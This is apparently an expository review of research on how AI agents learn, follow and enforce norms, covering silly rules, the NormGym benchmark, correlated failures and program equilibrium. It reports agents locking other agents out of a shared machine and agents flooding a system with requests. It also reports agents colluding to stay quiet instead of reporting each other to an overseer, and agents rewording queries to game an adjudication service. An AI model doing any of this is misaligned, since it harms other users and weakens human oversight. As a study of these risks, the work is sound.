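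Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules let members see whether their group still punishes violations. In their model, a potential violator meets a victim and a bystander, and obeys only if the bystander is someone who punishes. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander punishes and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's payoff is 0 either way. Members do not know how many others punish, and can leave the group for a payoff of 0. Ignoring the cost of punishing, staying is worthwhile if more than half of the others punish.

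Suppose that 80% of a group's members punish violations, but an agent has met ten members and only four of them did. If the group has only important rules, one more encounter raises the agent's estimate from 40% to about 44% on average. If the group also has enough silly rules to cover 19 of every 20 encounters, the agent meets 20 members in the same time. About 16 of them punish, which raises its estimate to about 67%, and it risks a loss only in the one encounter that involves an important rule. The same information helps members leave sooner if punishers have become rare. In the simulations, groups with many easy-to-follow silly rules were better at surviving a mistaken belief that punishers were rare, and they broke up faster when enforcement had failed.

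However, the rules must reduce members' payoffs very little. A member that punishes loses a small amount in every encounter by signalling that it will punish. If 80% of members punish, a member gains an average of 0.3 from each important encounter, since it is the victim only half the time. If each signal takes away 0.02, the member loses 0.4 over the 20 encounters and is better off leaving. If each takes away 0.0005, it loses only 0.01. In the simulations, when each signal took away 0.02, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed, while those with few survived.

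A market for AI agents could require a harmless tag on every offer and monitor whether agents keep refusing offers without it. This might reveal the slow loss of vigilance that Galan and Izquierdo found in Axelrod's game. But the model assumes that members who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones, and a program that automatically rejects untagged offers is no evidence that anyone would act against fraud. A misaligned agent could also watch for missing tags and defect once other agents stopped refusing untagged offers.

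Köster and colleagues tested whether a silly rule helps agents learn to enforce rules at all. Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, and from 100 steps after eating it an agent earned only 1 point per berry. In the versions with a taboo, an agent that ate a forbidden berry appeared to the others in a different colour. An agent that punished such an offender gained 15 points, and the offender lost 35. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20 points.

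Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. A taboo on that berry helped, and adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped more. Some groups with only the first taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, but no group with both taboos did. But the extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, because punishment itself took points away.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a 2022 journal article, is now mainly of historical interest. Its agents learned everything by trial and error, unlike language models. The experiment also rewarded agents for punishing the right target, which removed the second-order dilemma.

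### Reading norms from other agents' behaviour

Researchers use silly rules to test language models because a model cannot have learned an arbitrary local rule in training. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a model in a simulated place, such as a café or shop, with five to nine scripted agents and one of 50 hidden rules, such as which door to use or how to queue. A red X briefly marks any agent that breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the model has to run new errands without breaking the rule.

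Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. Stronger models have appeared since. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7%, so the main difficulty was working out the rule. People scored 88%, but that figure uses the best human result for each rule, so it overstates how well people typically do.

The models learned most from their own penalties, less from those of others and almost nothing from seeing what others did unpunished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but dropped the belief only after receiving a penalty itself. The test gave the models a permanent record of violations but only the last ten steps of everything else. This could explain why they learned so little from permitted behaviour, but not why they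 learned less from others' violations than from their own.

Punishment deters people partly by example. If every new agent learns a rule only after being penalized, newcomers alone will probably commit about 1,000 violations a day in a market that admits 1,000 new agents a day. The obvious remedy is to describe the rule and its penalties in writing. The purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested complied far more often after reading that another company had been fined.

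In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that agents also copy habits that nobody enforces. They had an agent join a debate whose members shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. When individual members had quirks, the newcomer copied those too, even when the quirks were long enough to use up a strict word limit. Children, in contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside.

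GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar test in NormGym. Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, and the model still scored perfectly on six of eight rules. But they chose rules that it had already mastered, and the red X showed at once who had broken the rule. The newcomer in the debate was a small model, though in some versions a stronger one edited its messages. The only sanction it saw was a refusal to answer. Real communities seldom mark offenders as clearly as the red X does, so the debate is probably the more realistic test. An agent that cannot tell a rule from a habit is likely to punish the wrong behaviour.

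### Caring about the penalty and about the rule

Sanctions work on people because most of them mind losing money, company or respect. A language model may not mind. In the simulated town, Anchor kept offending despite dozens of sanctions. Human groups also have indifferent members, such as the Awá man who did not change his arrows when he was mocked. Groups cope because most members do care and can exclude the rest. Exclusion also works on an indifferent AI agent if it cannot return under another name. If the agent has an owner who cares about money, a fine can work on the owner.

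An agent can also know a norm without being disposed to follow it. Anthropic suggests that language models have inherited what people wrote about norms and reputation, but not necessarily the dispositions people develop by living with them. One of its experiments gave a model reports from four scouts, one of which lied, without warning the model that any might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, decision accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for the newer Mythos 5. The experiment tested trust rather than obedience to norms, but agents need to notice lies before they can punish them. The results suggest that newer models are getting better at recognizing unreliable sources.

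*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes measuring obedience by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. Someone who values a norm for its own sake should keep following it when the reward disappears. Results for models are mixed. Gemini 3 Flash became much less compliant once a purchasing rule came with a small fine, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's coding tests.

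Training can produce something that behaves like a disposition, and developers have far more control over training than parents have over upbringing. No one knows how well such a disposition would hold under much greater temptation. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that today's models get their tendencies mainly from being trained to be helpful and harmless, so they may be a poor guide to future agents trained for other purposes.

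### Members that fail together

Enforcing a rule requires someone who still follows it and is willing to object when another member breaks it. Human groups usually contain such people because people differ. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their payoffs. Retaliation is of little use once every agent is defecting. Agents also converged on harmless choices. In a software project, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name.

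Suppose a group of ten can cope with three defectors at once but not four, and each member defects in 5% of rounds. If they decide independently, four or more defect together in about 0.1% of rounds. If they always make the same decision, all ten defect in 5% of rounds, so the group fails about 50 times as often. Safety tests that examine one agent at a time would give the same result in both cases.

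Similarity can in principle help cooperation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 otherwise), an agent that expects its partner to make the same choice with probability r gets 2r on average by cooperating and

r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r

by defecting. Cooperating is better if r is above 3/4. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason like this, because its own choice does not cause its partner's. Anthropic's agents evidently did not profit from being alike.

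People also fail together, as in bank runs. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than its own did, since they will have different developers and see different information. That expectation is reasonable but not safe to rely on, because pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical pairs in the Cournot experiment. A platform could check how much its agents vary by giving each of them the same decision separately and counting how often they agree. It could also add variety, for example by making agents wait random intervals before they compete for a resource.

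### When one member can overpower the rest

According to Hadfield and colleagues, anthropologists largely agree that the earliest human societies were deliberately egalitarian and disapproved of "big-man" behaviour. Mockery and exclusion can restrain a bully as long as the group is stronger than any one member. Suppose an agent can gain 50 by seizing a shared resource, and each of ten others can make it lose 9. The threatened loss of 90 deters it. If it can first disable five of them, the other five can make it lose only 45, which is less than it would gain.

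Direct evidence from AI agents is limited and comes mainly from Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one program, in which some agents locked others out. The agents had equal abilities and rights over the machine, so whichever acted first could overpower the others. Those locked out then could not make the winner restore their access.

Human societies usually deter defection with an authority stronger than any member, but that authority must be restrained too. Hadfield and colleagues stress that even a powerful government depends on police, judges and ordinary citizens who may refuse to cooperate when it breaks the law. If AI agents did these people's work and obeyed whoever ran them, the government would no longer face that restraint.

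Hadfield and colleagues want AI agents to take part in enforcement, for instance by refusing to buy from a firm that ignores court orders. If 70 of a firm's 100 customers buy through agents that don't consider whether it obeys court orders, the firm has much less to fear from a boycott. On a technical platform, peer punishment also needs members that none of the others can lock out.

### Enforcement at machine speed

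Anthropic also had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they began sending requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. If a human moderator had taken ten minutes to step in, a single agent could have sent another 18,000 requests in that time.

Software can enforce some rules just as fast. A cap on each agent's requests would have stopped the flood, if agents could not create extra identities. Rules that need judgement, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, are harder to enforce quickly. One option is to hold agents' payments until somebody has checked the deal. That delay is acceptable for buying furniture but much less so for trading shares.

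Hadfield and colleagues would instead speed up the judgement. They propose *Model Specification Institutions*, in which citizens' panels, experts or juries write a standard, provide examples and run a service that agents can consult before they act. Suppose a local politician urges a retailer's purchasing agent to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. A trade association's service could answer that members' agents do not respond to political pressure. It would refer difficult cases to a human jury or to a model that predicts the jury's verdict, and regularly compare the predictions with real verdicts. The predictions are the weak point, because agents could reword a question until they got the answer they wanted.

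### Agreements between programs that can read each other

In some respects agents should be easier to govern than people. Most human misconduct leaves an incomplete record, but the signed log in the simulated town could prove every reported crime. A program can also make a binding commitment by showing its partner the code that will choose its move, whereas a person who promises to cooperate may change their mind.

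Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, illustrate it with a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If A submits CliqueBot, these are the results with the payoffs used above:

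| B submits | A's move | B's move | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| A program that always defects | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | 3, 0 |

If A submits CliqueBot, B gets 2 by submitting it too. Any other program makes A's CliqueBot defect, which leaves B with at most 1. The same is true of A, so neither gains by switching, and they cooperate without a fine, a mediator or a second round.

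CliqueBot is fragile, because an extra space in the other program's code is enough to make it defect. A sturdier program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one within a set length. It can cooperate with programs written differently from itself, and no other program can exploit it. Andrew Critch and co-authors proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate.

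Program equilibrium shares two weaknesses with other mechanisms. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. A hostile player can also reduce its partner's payoff from 2 to 1 by submitting a program that defects, so the arrangement is not 1-immune.

Neural networks do not yet meet the theory's conditions. Another program must be able to prove from an agent's code what the agent will do, but nobody can currently prove how a large network with billions of weights will respond to every input. Comparing weights, as CliqueBot compares code, would not be enough, because two copies with different prompts may act differently. Each side also needs assurance that the agent it inspected is the one that will act. Owners have commercial reasons to keep weights and prompts secret, so agents may know little more about each other than that they come from the same company.

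Having the model write a short program that plays for it partly solves this problem. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models could understand such programs. They removed telltale class names from the programs and asked whether each program would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, judged correctly in 88% of cases. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents read each other's programs and rewrite their own over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. These results are encouraging, and the models are now old, but the program commits the agent only to the moves the program makes. A purchasing agent could submit an honest bidding program and still lie to the seller by email.

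Greater openness can also help agents collude against a human overseer. Duclaux and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to represent agents that could either report one another to the overseer or keep quiet together. In their simulations, the more the programs knew about each other, the more they cooperated, which here meant keeping quiet. So although agents that trade may need to see each other's code, agents that check each other's work should probably know as little about each other as possible.

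### Dispositions, institutions or both

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on agents' own dispositions or on rules enforced from outside. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that a fixed document such as a constitution is not enough, because what societies accept keeps changing. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) would build flexibility into the agent's own reasoning. The agent would interpret a rule by considering what the people it affects would agree to, and so would recognise that an "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer matter once the emergency is over. That would make agents less rigid, but an agent looking for an excuse could use the same freedom to justify breaking a rule.

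Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to test a model together with the institution it will work in, because agents that behave well individually can still harm one another as a group. Pierucci and colleagues, who designed governance graphs, go further and want safety to rest mainly on incentives. Hadfield and colleagues, like Anthropic, call for work on both the agents and their institutions.

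Institutions and good values are both needed. An institution can restrain an agent whose owner wants it to do harm, which other developers cannot do by training their own agents well. But effort that cannot be verified under a contract depends on the agent's own values. Generosity alone is not enough because, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out, an agent with access to somebody's money should not give it away without permission.

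Hadfield and colleagues say that agents should punish one another, since a social order depends on members who do. At present, agents seem too unreliable to decide whom to punish. Small models have punished the most generous members of their groups, fine-tuned agents have accused innocent rivals, and newcomers have mistaken habits for rules. Hadfield and Weingast's theory suggests a compromise, because it separates deciding what counts as a violation from punishing it. An institution could identify violations and publish the violators' names, and agents would only have to refuse to deal with those on the list. Many agents could then share the enforcement without each having to interpret the norms correctly, although corrupting the list would become very profitable.

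It is also unclear whose norms an agent should adopt. An agent that readily adopts its group's norms will do so even in a cartel or a team that cheats on its tests. Human societies handle this by ranking their norms. In the United States, as Hadfield and colleagues note, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children. An agent would similarly have to put the law above its group's customs. NormGym cannot test whether models do this, because all its rules are harmless and following them is always the right answer. A version in which the community punishes agents for refusing to take part in a fraud would be a better test, and a model that scores high on the current version might well fail it.
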